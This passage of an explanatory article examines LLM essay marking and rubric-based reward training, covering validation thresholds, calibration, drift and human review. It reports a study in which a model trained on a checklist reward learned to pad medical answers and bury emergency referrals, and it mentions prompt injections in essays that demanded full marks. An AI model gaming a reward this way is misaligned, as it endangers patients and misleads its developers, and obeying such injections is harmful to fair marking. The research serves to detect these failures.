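The figures for single essays on individual criteria come from organisation, the criterion with the widest range. The largest gap between averages was for content, where GPT-4o gave 16.1 marks more than the academics when it marked all the essays in one chat. Kay and colleagues attribute the better match on overall marks to combining the criteria. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, but an engine that is too generous on every criterion will still be too generous overall.

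Agreement on average also concealed large errors on individual essays. The researchers' statistical model predicts that the LLMs would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80, so a 30-mark difference would almost disappear. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay that one academic marked at 80 may have been lucky. But luck doesn't explain why the LLMs' marks on single criteria had only 28 to 76 per cent of the spread of the human marks.

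Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) presents its results as evidence that AI can't replace human markers. The data support a narrower conclusion, since they cover one module and two models from one company, which has since released stronger models. But errors that cancel out in the overall mark are a problem with any engine, so anyone who wants to know whether an engine's feedback on content is sound has to check its content marks directly.

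### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

Compensation does more harm when developers train a model on the total, because the model can learn which points are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this harm in medicine by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO, using an LLM judge's weighted checklist score as the reward.

The trained model was then scored on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each request, the kind of checklist that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

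One test request was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. In another case, the reply ran for 2,165 characters before it advised calling 911.

The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the last two effects were negligible. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward by naming one extra item, even if it dropped its most important advice.

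### Grouping the same criteria

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. The model earns a group's points only if its answer meets every criterion in the group.

A small example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a hard criterion and an easy one are worth a point each, and a model meets the hard one 20 per cent of the time and the easy one 50 per cent, independently. If the points are added, learning to meet the easy criterion every time raises the expected reward by 0.5, and learning to meet the hard one every time raises it by 0.8. Now suppose the two form a group worth 2 points, which the model earns only if it meets both. Mastering the easy criterion now raises the expected reward by only 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4,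 while mastering the hard one still raises it by 0.8.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which withholds the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. To find out which change mattered, the researchers trained models with several versions of the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
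| Sum of all criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full ProRubric method recovered 38 per cent. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made almost no difference. Changing the weights didn't help either, even though that version also gave no points for formatting and repeated criteria. Weights change how many points each criterion is worth, but a model can still make up for failing a heavily weighted criterion by meeting enough lightly weighted ones.

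The overall score, for which the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, did as well as ProRubric. Every reward in the table ends up as one number, so reducing quality to a number can't by itself explain the large fall in appropriateness. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results did more damage.

None of the trained models in the table got back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds together the points for different groups, so a model can still raise its score by covering more ground. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. The untrained model also had an advantage on appropriateness because its short, cautious answers had less room to bury anything, though they left out much of what patients needed.

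### Where appropriateness did not collapse

The researchers ran the same comparison in four subjects. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. (The figure for medicine differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a smaller set of requests.)

Part of the difference comes from the criteria. Many medical criteria only require the answer to mention something, so the model can satisfy them by naming it. A science criterion might require the model to derive an energy threshold, which takes more than a mention. The science model had to add real material, but nobody had asked for much of it. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they suggest that the model may have worked its additions into the text instead of tacking them on.

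Two LLM judges compared answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66 per cent and the other in 94 per cent of the pairs they could decide. The results are less certain outside medicine. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 90 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. In dialogue, both preferred the trained model, even though its appropriateness score had fallen.

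Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in medicine and blamed rubrics with too little about errors and irrelevance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that adding up the criteria is also at fault, because the same criteria did less harm when grouped. But adding accounts for only part of the loss, and wording matters too. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5.

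An LLM also did the scoring in this study. On answers that doctors had already judged, it agreed with the doctors almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it did worse on complex answers. The broad result is probably sound, because it held across two model sizes and repeated training runs. The small differences between the best versions are not reliable enough to choose one over another.

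### Sub-scores that fall as the total rises

A total can rise while some of its parts get worse. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) looked for this while training the same small model on general chat requests. They sorted the criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising during training, but the communication style score levelled off.

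The groups overlap, since a reply that reasons well will usually follow instructions too. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that removes from each score whatever the scores before it in the list can predict. After this adjustment, factual reliability and communication style declined relative to what the other scores would suggest, though the original scores may not have fallen. The result may also depend on the order of the list.

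The evidence on conciseness is more direct. Criteria that asked for brief replies carried a third of the weight for communication style, and the score on those criteria fell steadily throughout training. The model was listing irrelevant or repeated content to satisfy more of the other criteria. A developer would have seen nothing wrong in the total score and only a plateau in the communication style score. Sub-scores also combine several measures, so they can hide a decline in one of them just as the total can.

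Xia and colleagues also tried giving each group of criteria equal influence, regardless of its size. They standardised each group's scores separately before averaging them, much as PEARL did for its eight teaching qualities. Late in training, this raised the average win rate on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5 per cent. In medicine, where the criteria were already spread more evenly, the gain was only about 2 points, no better than that from rubric dropout. Equal influence is still a value judgement, because conciseness counts for more if someone lists it as its own group.

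### The case for one number

Many decisions need a single ranking or a cut-off. A university with 100 places has to decide which applicants get them, and a licensing board has to decide who passes. If examiners send the university three separate scores, its staff will have to combine them anyway, perhaps weighting them differently for each applicant. With a published formula, the weights are at least the same for everyone, and people can object to them.

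The case for a single score is also statistical. Sub-scores rest on less evidence than the total, so they contain more random error, and they often rise and fall together. In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a sub-score is worth reporting only if it predicts the student's true level on that skill better than the total does. Sandip Sinharay later applied this test to a range of real exams and found that many sub-scores failed it.

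It may seem odd that a total could measure content better than the content mark does. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with the same spread and the same reliability, which is the share of the differences in marks that reflects real differences between students. The table shows how much of the real difference in content each score would explain:

| Reliability of each mark | Correlation between the true skills | Explained by the content mark | Explained by the total |
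|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 80% | 66% |

When skills in content, organisation and language are strongly correlated, the marks for organisation and language carry almost as much information about content as the content mark does, and averaging all three cancels out some of the error. The content mark alone is a better measure of content than the average only when the skills are fairly distinct.

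Results from LLM markers give this argument some support. When GPT-5.1 Instant marked the same bioscience essays five times, its overall marks had a consistency of 0.82, where 1 is perfect, but its marks for credibility had a consistency of only 0.50. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports that the best of five open models agreed with human markers at a QWK of 0.60 when it gave a single mark, 0.41 on a dataset with three separate traits, and 0.32 on one with six. The datasets had different essays and scales, so the number of marks may not be the reason for the drop.

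The statistical argument is strongest when nobody is trying to raise the score, because it depends on skills being correlated, and optimisation can weaken that correlation. Students who practise only their language, or a model that learns to satisfy one kind of criterion, can move from the first row of the table towards the third. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, conciseness fell while most other scores rose, so the total was a poor guide to conciseness. A sub-score that adds little to a student's report may therefore be essential for someone training a chatbot.

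### Halo

Sub-scores may be similar because the skills really do go together, or because the marker's overall impression affects every mark, which is called the halo effect. Suppose essay A would get 2 for content and 5 for each of two other qualities, but the marker's overall impression is a 4, the average, and the marker moves each mark halfway towards it. The marks become 3, 4.5 and 4.5. The total is still 12, so nobody who looks only at totals will notice, but the essay now meets a minimum of 3 for content.

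Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve LLMs for halo, the tendency of a judge's overall impression of an essay to influence its scores on separate criteria. The models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays on the five criteria of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's quality, each criterion's difficulty and each judge's severity, which varied widely, then measured the correlation between the remaining differences on the five criteria. Without halo, this correlation should be near zero. Across the judges, it averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

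Sunkavalli preregistered a prediction that LLMs would show more halo than trained human markers. Human halo averaged 0.15 across two sets of English essays. The gap between LLMs and humans was just large enough to meet the standard set in advance, but the LLM and human figures came from different essays, languages and rubrics.

The result reversed when the LLMs and the humans marked the same English essays on the same traits:

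| Essays | Median halo of the LLMs | Halo of the two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM showed more halo than the worse of the two humans on either set. But the human figures also depended on the method: the same markers' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the LLMs. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same essays, but Sunkavalli added it only after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved. Neither comparison justifies claiming that LLMs show either more or less halo than people.

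The same audit tested a simple way to reduce halo. Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models for each mark in a separate call, instead of asking for all five at once. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. When a model gives all five marks in one reply, the earlier marks can influence the later ones, which may explain part of the effect. Separate calls make the marks more independent but not necessarily more accurate, so a school would still have to compare each one with human marks.

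### What to report instead

The simplest alternative to a total is a profile, which lists the separate marks. A student can see what to work on from essay A's profile of 2, 5 and 5. But each mark needs its own evidence and its own check against human markers, and with five separate calls, the model has to process the essay five times. Detailed instructions don't always improve a profile. Kucia and colleagues found that full rubric descriptions raised their best model's agreement with humans on single overall marks but lowered it on separate traits.

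A rubric's wording may matter more than its length. According to Times Higher Education, the bioscience study suggested that LLMs might better recognise very good and very bad work if rubrics described each level in clearly different terms, because they struggle to distinguish words such as "good" and "excellent". Kay and colleagues did not test this.

Minimum requirements limit how far strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. An exam board could require at least 3 for content, whatever the total, just as ClinTutor-R1 gave a heavily negative reward to any reply with a serious safety fault. But with minimums, a single marking error can fail a student who should have passed. Suppose a student deserves to pass on all seven criteria, and the marker judges each correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, she has only about a 70 per cent chance of passing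 all seven. Minimums therefore work best for the few criteria where failure is unacceptable.

Single scores can also leave a model too little to learn from. When ProRubric put every criterion into one group, all the replies in about two thirds of the training sets received the same reward, so the rewards did not show which reply was better.

A school could also report an uncertainty range with each mark. The range has to come from comparisons with human markers rather than repeated runs of the same model. When GPT-5.1 Instant marked an essay again, its overall mark typically varied by only about 2 points, yet the models in that study differed from the human marker by up to 24. At Cambridge, the machine marks in the OPRAISE study were out by 5.2 marks on average. If such errors follow a bell curve around zero, a 95 per cent range would extend about 13 marks in each direction. An essay marked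 at 62 could then deserve anything from 49 (a Third) to 75 (a First). Reporting a range that wide is honest, but someone else still has to make the decision. Narrowing the range would require more markers or more work from each student.

Written reasons give the student and the teacher something to check. If the reason given for essay A's score of 2 is that its evidence is invented, the teacher can look up the evidence and either confirm the mark or change it. This takes time, which schools hoped to save by using a machine. An LLM may also give a plausible reason that isn't why it gave the mark. Williamson warns that even experts find such marks hard to explain, so a teacher should treat the reason as a claim about the essay and check it against the essay.

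## How can you tell whether a score still tracks quality?

A teacher can check one mark by rereading the essay, but a school that relies on thousands of marks has to check the scoring engine. Before anyone uses the scores, the school needs to check what the engine rewards. It then has to keep checking for as long as the engine is in use, because both the software and the students can change.

### A list of what should move the score

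First, people who know the construct write down which changes to a response should raise the score, lower it or leave it alone. They should do this before they see any results, because almost any result looks reasonable once someone has thought of an explanation. They then make those changes to real responses and score them again.

The toy formula from earlier does badly on such a list. It gives the essay on phones 3.09 once the spelling is correct.

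| Change to the essay | What the mark should do | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell one word | Fall slightly | Falls to 2.79 |
| Delete the sentence with the real reason | Fall | Rises to 3.12 |
| Replace the invented claim with a true one of the same length | Rise | Stays at 3.09 |
| Put the sentences in random order | Fall | Stays at 3.09 |
| Paste in a second copy | Stay the same or fall | Rises to 3.95 |

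Only the misspelling changes the mark in the right direction. Deleting the sentence that gives the essay's one good reason raises the mark, because that sentence has unusually short words and the gain in average word length slightly outweighs the loss of 17 words. A school could reject this formula without collecting any human marks.

Testing a real engine requires many essays and a harmless change for comparison, such as a paraphrase. An LLM may give the same essay a slightly different mark each time, so a change matters only if it moves the average mark by more than the paraphrase does.

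The list should also cover responses that deserve no marks. In their paper on generative AI scoring, Casabianca and colleagues mention answers in the wrong language, answers on another topic and copies of the question. An engine should give these a 0 or send them to a person. The researchers also tried prompt injection, in which the answer contains an instruction to give full marks, and it worked on some LLMs but not others.

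### Human marks at every level and for every group

The next step is to compare the engine with human markers. Testing companies widely use thresholds from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which set out how ETS researchers thought an engine should qualify for use alongside human markers in high-stakes tests.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
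| Agreement between machine and human marks | QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 |
| Degradation, the drop from human–human to machine–human agreement | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference, the gap between average marks divided by their standard deviation | Less than 0.15 |

The first threshold is a correlation of 0.70, at which the engine accounts for about half of the variance in the human marks (0.7² = 0.49). The limit on degradation matters when people agree very closely. If two humans correlate at 0.94 and the machine correlates with them at 0.75, the machine passes the first test but fails the second. The last threshold limits how much harsher or more lenient the machine can be than the human markers. On a six-point scale where marks have a standard deviation of 1, the machine's average may be up to 0.15 points away from the human average.

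An engine can meet these limits overall and still treat some students unfairly. If it marks one fifth of students 0.4 points too low and everyone else 0.1 points too high, the overall gap is zero. The school therefore has to calculate the gap separately for each group, such as students who share a first language. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats the standardised mean difference within a demographic group as a measure of bias, provided that the sample includes enough members of that group.

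Errors at different score levels can cancel out too. Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4, now a very old model, mark GRE essays, and its agreement with human marks was fairly high, at 0.76. But its median mark was a point higher than the human mark for essays that humans had given a 1, 2 or 3, and a point lower for essays they had given a 6. Random error in the human marks can't explain all of this, because e-rater's median mark matched the human mark at every level except 6.

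The thresholds can also conflict with better statistics. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, examine a measure called PRMSE. It compares the machine's marks with an estimate of the true score, which is the average that an essay would get from a very large number of markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the machine) / (variance of the true scores)

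A PRMSE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average mark. The researchers report one test question on which the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and a mean difference of only 0.01, but a PRMSE of 0.25. The engine met the usual thresholds for use, although it predicted true scores poorly. The researchers don't explain the conflict, and there is no agreed minimum PRMSE. Estimating PRMSE also requires some responses with two human marks.

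The same study shows that an inaccurate score does more harm when it counts for more of the result. The researchers added random error to the machine's marks on one writing question until PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.46. In the full test of 32 questions, 97 per cent of students stayed in the performance level that human marks would have given them, compared with 90 per cent in a version with 16 questions. A school that gives one essay a year has no other questions to offset the error.

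### A held-out criterion

Agreement was one of five kinds of evidence Williamson and colleagues wanted. The others were the fit between the engine and the test's purpose, relationships with independent measures, consistent results across tasks, and the consequences for test-takers overall and for subgroups. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, describe such evidence as a chain of assumptions running from the student's performance to the use of the score. If an early assumption fails, for example because the engine is biased against one group, the argument fails even if the evidence for the later assumptions is good.

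An independent measure is most useful as a held-out criterion, a measure of quality that nobody used to build, train or optimise the score. For the fractions tutor, it could be a test the following week with new sums and no tutor. For essays, it could be coursework that specialist teachers mark without seeing the engine's scores. The unaided exam in the Turkish experiment was a held-out criterion, and it showed that GPT Base's gains in practice were not gains in learning.

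A correlation with such a measure is hard to judge on its own, so the school should calculate the same correlation for human marks. Suppose human essay marks correlate at 0.5 with a reading test and 0.6 with coursework, while the machine's marks correlate at 0.5 and 0.4. The machine's marks predict reading scores as well as the human marks do, but they miss something that helps students write good coursework.

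A held-out criterion can also stop being an independent check if developers use it for selection. If they try 50 versions of an engine and keep the one that best predicts coursework, they have optimised for coursework and need another measure to check the version they kept.

### Extra evidence for generative AI

Casabianca and colleagues argue that an LLM which marks from a prompt needs more evidence than older engines do, because nobody can inspect its features and its marks may change over time. Besides agreement with human marks, their list for such models includes:

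- a written justification for the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and any examples in it
- expert review of responses and marks at every score level, as for older engines
- expert review of the reasons that the model gives for its marks
- repeated scoring of the same responses over a period of time
- whatever is known about the model's training data and its performance on established tests of fairness

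They then filled in the list for GPT-4, using 1,581 responses from three high-stakes tests. Many entries were empty because the researchers had not repeated the scoring at different times, compared the marks with other tests or asked experts to annotate responses at each level, and the sample was too small to compare groups. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's reasons found them accurate in 65 per cent of cases. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4's marks on their own.

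Completing the list is expensive, and the paper warns that an off-the-shelf LLM may save less money than its buyers hope. But even an incomplete list is useful, because it lets a school see when a supplier has reported only a high QWK.

### Twelve judges with similar correlations

The August 2026 audit by Sunkavalli, which also measured halo, shows how much a correlation can leave out. It covered 2,377 essays: the 977 Portuguese practice essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English school essays, which only eleven of the twelve LLMs marked. On the Portuguese essays, every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average marks were far apart. These are four of the twelve:

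| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points on the same essays. A school that chose the model with the highest correlation would have got one that marked 147 points too low. QWK does fall when the averages differ, but a QWK of 0.30 doesn't show whether the engine is too severe, too lenient or inconsistent.

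Trained people differ much less than LLMs do. On the English essays, the two human markers' averages differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the LLMs' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. Eleven markers will usually span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were still 8 to 15 times as large for the LLMs as for the humans.

New versions of a model could be as different as models from rival companies:

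| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for scoring between two year groups of equal ability, its results would appear to fall sharply. Sunkavalli had predicted that such switches would change severity but not agreement. The prediction failed, because quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement, clearly changed in four of the five cases.

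Averaging several marks for each essay reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent bias. Nine of the twelve models reached a consistency of 0.80 or more (where 1 is perfect) with one mark per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, a second trained human's mark was closer to the first human's than even the best model's average of three marks was. If a scoring engine marks essays 50 points too low and also has a random error of 40 points, averaging 16 marks cuts the random error to 10 points but leaves the 50-point bias unchanged.

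The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it needs replication. Sunkavalli used LLMs extensively in the analysis and writing, and controls the record that dates the preregistered plan. The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that give no details of their markers, so it is uncertain how severe each model is by the real exam's standards. The 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on those marks, but it may depend on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the models from lenient to severe hardly changed in Portuguese but changed a good deal in English. All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in its software could partly explain the shifts between versions.

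### Calibration on 30 to 100 essays

Severity is fairly easy to correct. The school has people mark a sample of essays, finds the average difference between their marks and the engine's, and adds that difference to every mark. In Sunkavalli's tests on other essays, this lowered the typical error:

| Essays with human marks | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
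| 100 | 160 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen essays. Correcting the spread of the marks as well as their average lowered the error to 154. The remaining error comes from disagreement about which essays are better, which adjusting the scale cannot remove.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the cheap models wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent, so its total errors fell from 57 to 26 per cent. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should decide passes and fails unassisted. These tests of remedies were not preregistered.

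A constant correction also works only if the engine's error is the same for every essay. If the engine marks weak essays a point too high and strong essays a point too low, the average difference is zero and the correction does nothing. Sunkavalli found this compression toward the middle on two of the four English sets.

Kucia and colleagues estimated how many essays humans must mark to detect bias in an engine. For most combinations of model and criterion, 5 or 10 essays were enough, but one combination needed 1,460. The number depends on the size of the bias compared with the spread of the errors. If errors on single essays have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 10 essays are enough to detect a bias of 0.5 points, while a bias of 0.05 points, which rarely matters, needs about 1,000. The smallest estimates are probably too low, because Kucia and colleagues enlarged each sample until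 a bias appeared, which sometimes happens by chance.

### A monitor of 20 essays

Once the engine is in use, the school needs to know when the software changes. The school can keep a fixed set of essays with their old marks, rescore them after every update and on a regular schedule, and test whether the average has changed. Casabianca and colleagues recommend this practice because it separates a change in the engine from a change in the students.

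Sunkavalli found that 20 essays would have revealed four of the five version shifts at least 86 per cent of the time, with a false alarm in about one check in 20. Detecting the 19-point shift between versions of Claude Opus required about 100 essays. If the differences on single essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays is uncertain by about 11 points (50/√20), which is too much to detect a 19-point shift reliably. Over 100 essays, the uncertainty is 5 points.

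The school needs to save the old marks, because the old model may become unavailable. The company that served Claude Sonnet 4 withdrew Sunkavalli's access to it partway through the study.

### A school whose average rises by half a point

To check whether students have learned to raise their machine scores without writing better, the school needs human marks on new essays, because a fixed set of essays can't show this. The clearest sign is a machine average that rises while human marks on a random sample stay level. Other signs are easier to monitor, such as longer essays, the same phrases in many students' essays, or marks bunched just above the pass line. None of these other signs is proof. For example, students who are learning to write also tend to write more.

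Suppose a school's average machine mark rises from 3.4 in autumn to 3.9 in summer, on a scale from 1 to 6. The school takes 100 random essays from each term, removes the names and dates, mixes them together and has teachers mark them without seeing the machine's scores. The teachers mark both terms' essays together because they might have become stricter between autumn and summer. Their average mark is 3.4 for both terms.

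If human marks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of 100 essays has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.28 points. Level marks would therefore let the school rule out a real gain of 0.5 points, but not one of 0.2. With only 20 essays from each term, the margin would be 0.62 points, and the school could not rule out even a gain of 0.5.

The school then has the current engine mark the autumn essays again, which helps to identify the cause:

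| Machine average, autumn to summer | Blind human average | Autumn essays with the current engine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | No change | Writing has improved |
| +0.5 | No change | +0.5 | The engine has become more lenient |
| +0.5 | No change | No change | Students write more of what the engine overvalues |

Suppose the autumn essays still average 3.4. The engine has not changed, so the essays must have changed. If the engine were the toy formula, which adds 0.02 points per word, 25 extra words per essay would explain the whole rise. With a more complex engine, the school could delete the suspected padding or stock phrases from the summer essays and see whether the marks fall back. It should also check for improvements that the teachers' marks leave out. For example, if spelling has improved and the teachers were told to ignore it, part of the rise may be genuine.

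The earlier calibration is no longer reliable in this case because it came from essays by students who were not yet writing for the engine. Using it now would make the summer marks half a point too high.

### Faults that the human marks share

Every check has limits. Altered essays test only for weaknesses someone thought of, and random samples usually miss rare flaws. A held-out criterion, such as next year's coursework, may arrive too late to help the students who were scored.

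The most serious problem with checking scores against human marks is that human markers can make the same mistake as the engine. If the teachers in the example were also impressed by longer essays and stock phrases, their average would rise by half a point too, and the school would conclude that the essays had improved. Calibration would not help, since it only brings the engine's scores closer to the teachers'.

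Length may be an example of this. In one large set of American school essays, Kucia and colleagues found that the correlation with length was 0.71 for human marks and 0.47 for their best model's marks. They think the model avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But the longer essays may have been better, and the correlations don't show which explanation is correct. If Kucia and colleagues are right, an engine trained to imitate the human marks would match them more closely but assess writing less accurately. On a different set of essays, by students learning English, the model's marks correlated with length more strongly than the human marks did.

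The original list of alterations can expose a fault that the engine shares with human markers, because it doesn't rely on human marks being right. The school can test its own markers by giving half of them the essay on phones with the invented claim about France, and the other half the same essay with a true claim in its place. If the average mark is the same over many such essays, the markers are not checking facts, and agreement with them can't show that the engine checks facts.

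## How can human judgement stay in charge of the result?

Even an engine that has passed every check will give some students the wrong mark. A school can have people look for those marks and correct them. How many they correct depends on which scripts they read, whether they see the engine's mark before reading, and how willing they are to overrule it.

### OPRAISE's three scenarios

OPRAISE describes three ways a university might adopt AI marking. In the first, quality assurance, a person and an AI mark every essay separately, and a large difference between their marks triggers a review. In the second, the AI is a marking assistant. It might sort essays by predicted quality or uncertainty so that people can start with the difficult ones, or it might expand a marker's brief comments into fuller feedback. In the third, the AI is the primary marker, and people check a sample of its marks or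 look over their distribution.

The researchers also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants saw marking as part of a "social contract" in which students work hard on an essay and someone they respect takes it seriously. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. They accepted, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less tolerant of differences between a person and an AI. Yet when the researchers showed them feedback of similar length, they found it hard to tell whether a person or an AI had written it. They therefore object partly to who does the marking, and a more accurate engine would not remove that objection.

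These were small groups at three universities. ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, writes in its summary that "many" students would feel cheated, but 11 students are too few to support that claim.

The project's advisory board of academics, students and outside experts agreed that people must keep final authority over marks, however much a university uses AI. The board also wanted a person to interpret any large disagreement between human and machine marks. But a university can adopt this policy and still have markers who approve whatever the machine suggests. OPRAISE lists this as an open question, since heavy workloads and ordinary cognitive biases may lead markers to defer to the AI.

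### Ten thousand scripts

Suppose an exam board uses an engine to mark 10,000 scripts, and 1,000 of the marks are wrong, meaning that a panel of experts would have given clearly different ones. The engine flags 2,000 scripts as doubtful, including 600 of those with wrong marks. A reviewer who corrects all 600 leaves 400 errors in the results, while one who corrects only half of them leaves 700.

errors left = wrong marks − (wrong marks reviewed × share corrected)

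The same formula works for the other arrangements in which the machine marks first:

| Arrangement | Scripts people read | Errors left if reviewers correct all they meet | Errors left if they correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random sample of a tenth | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Flagged scripts only | 2,000 | 400 | 700 |
| A person approves every mark | 10,000 | 0 | 500 |

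A reviewer who carefully checks 2,000 flagged scripts leaves fewer errors than one who reads all 10,000 but accepts every automated score. Having a human check every mark is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer trusts the scores too readily.

Checking the random sample corrects very few marks, but it lets the board estimate how many are wrong overall. If 100 of the 1,000 sampled marks are wrong, the board can estimate an error rate of 10 per cent, give or take about 2 points, and decide whether to have people mark everything again. The flagged scripts can't provide that estimate because 30 per cent of their marks are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. A board that relies on flags should also sample the unflagged scripts, since otherwise nobody will read them.

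Errors caused by proxies are the most likely to escape review. The flags catch more errors if the engine is uncertain when it is wrong, but Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their accuracy. An engine that gives too much weight to fluency may give a high mark, with high confidence, to a fluent essay built on an invented fact. Flagging essays on which several models disagree can also miss errors that the models share. OPRAISE's three models, for example, all undermarked the best essays.

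In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a membership body for people and companies that work with assessment technology, describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated human marks more than 91 per cent of the time across tens of thousands of responses. People reviewed the low-confidence marks. This is promising, but a buyer would also need to know how many of the confident marks were wrong.

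### A second marker nobody sees

In the quality-assurance scenario, the person marks first and doesn't see the machine's mark, so it can't influence her. ETS used e-rater this way on the GRE.

If people and the machine each get 1,000 of the 10,000 scripts wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 100. Exactly one of them will be wrong on another 1,800. If a third marker settles all of those correctly, no more than about 100 errors remain. But suppose the machine makes the same mistake on half of the scripts that people get wrong, perhaps because both overrate long essays. Then 500 scripts get the same wrong mark from both, and nobody looks at them again.

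Under this arrangement, people read every script once and 1,800 of them twice. That saves nothing compared with single marking, but a lot compared with having two people mark everything.

The board must also decide how large a difference should trigger a review. If human and machine marks differ by as much as in the OPRAISE study, and the differences follow a bell curve around zero, a limit of 10 marks would send about one essay in eight to review at Cambridge and one in three at Manchester Metropolitan. Many would be excellent or very weak essays that the human had marked correctly, because the machine pulls marks towards the middle. A marker who learns that every 80 is queried may start giving 74s, so reviewers need to know about the machine's bias before they settle disputes.

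England's exam regulator, Ofqual, prefers this use of AI. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI could help to detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking but was not ready to mark alone, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Looking for patterns is less demanding than judging single scripts, so an engine that often misjudges individual essays may still show that an examiner became much stricter in the afternoon.

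### Reviewers who see the machine's mark first

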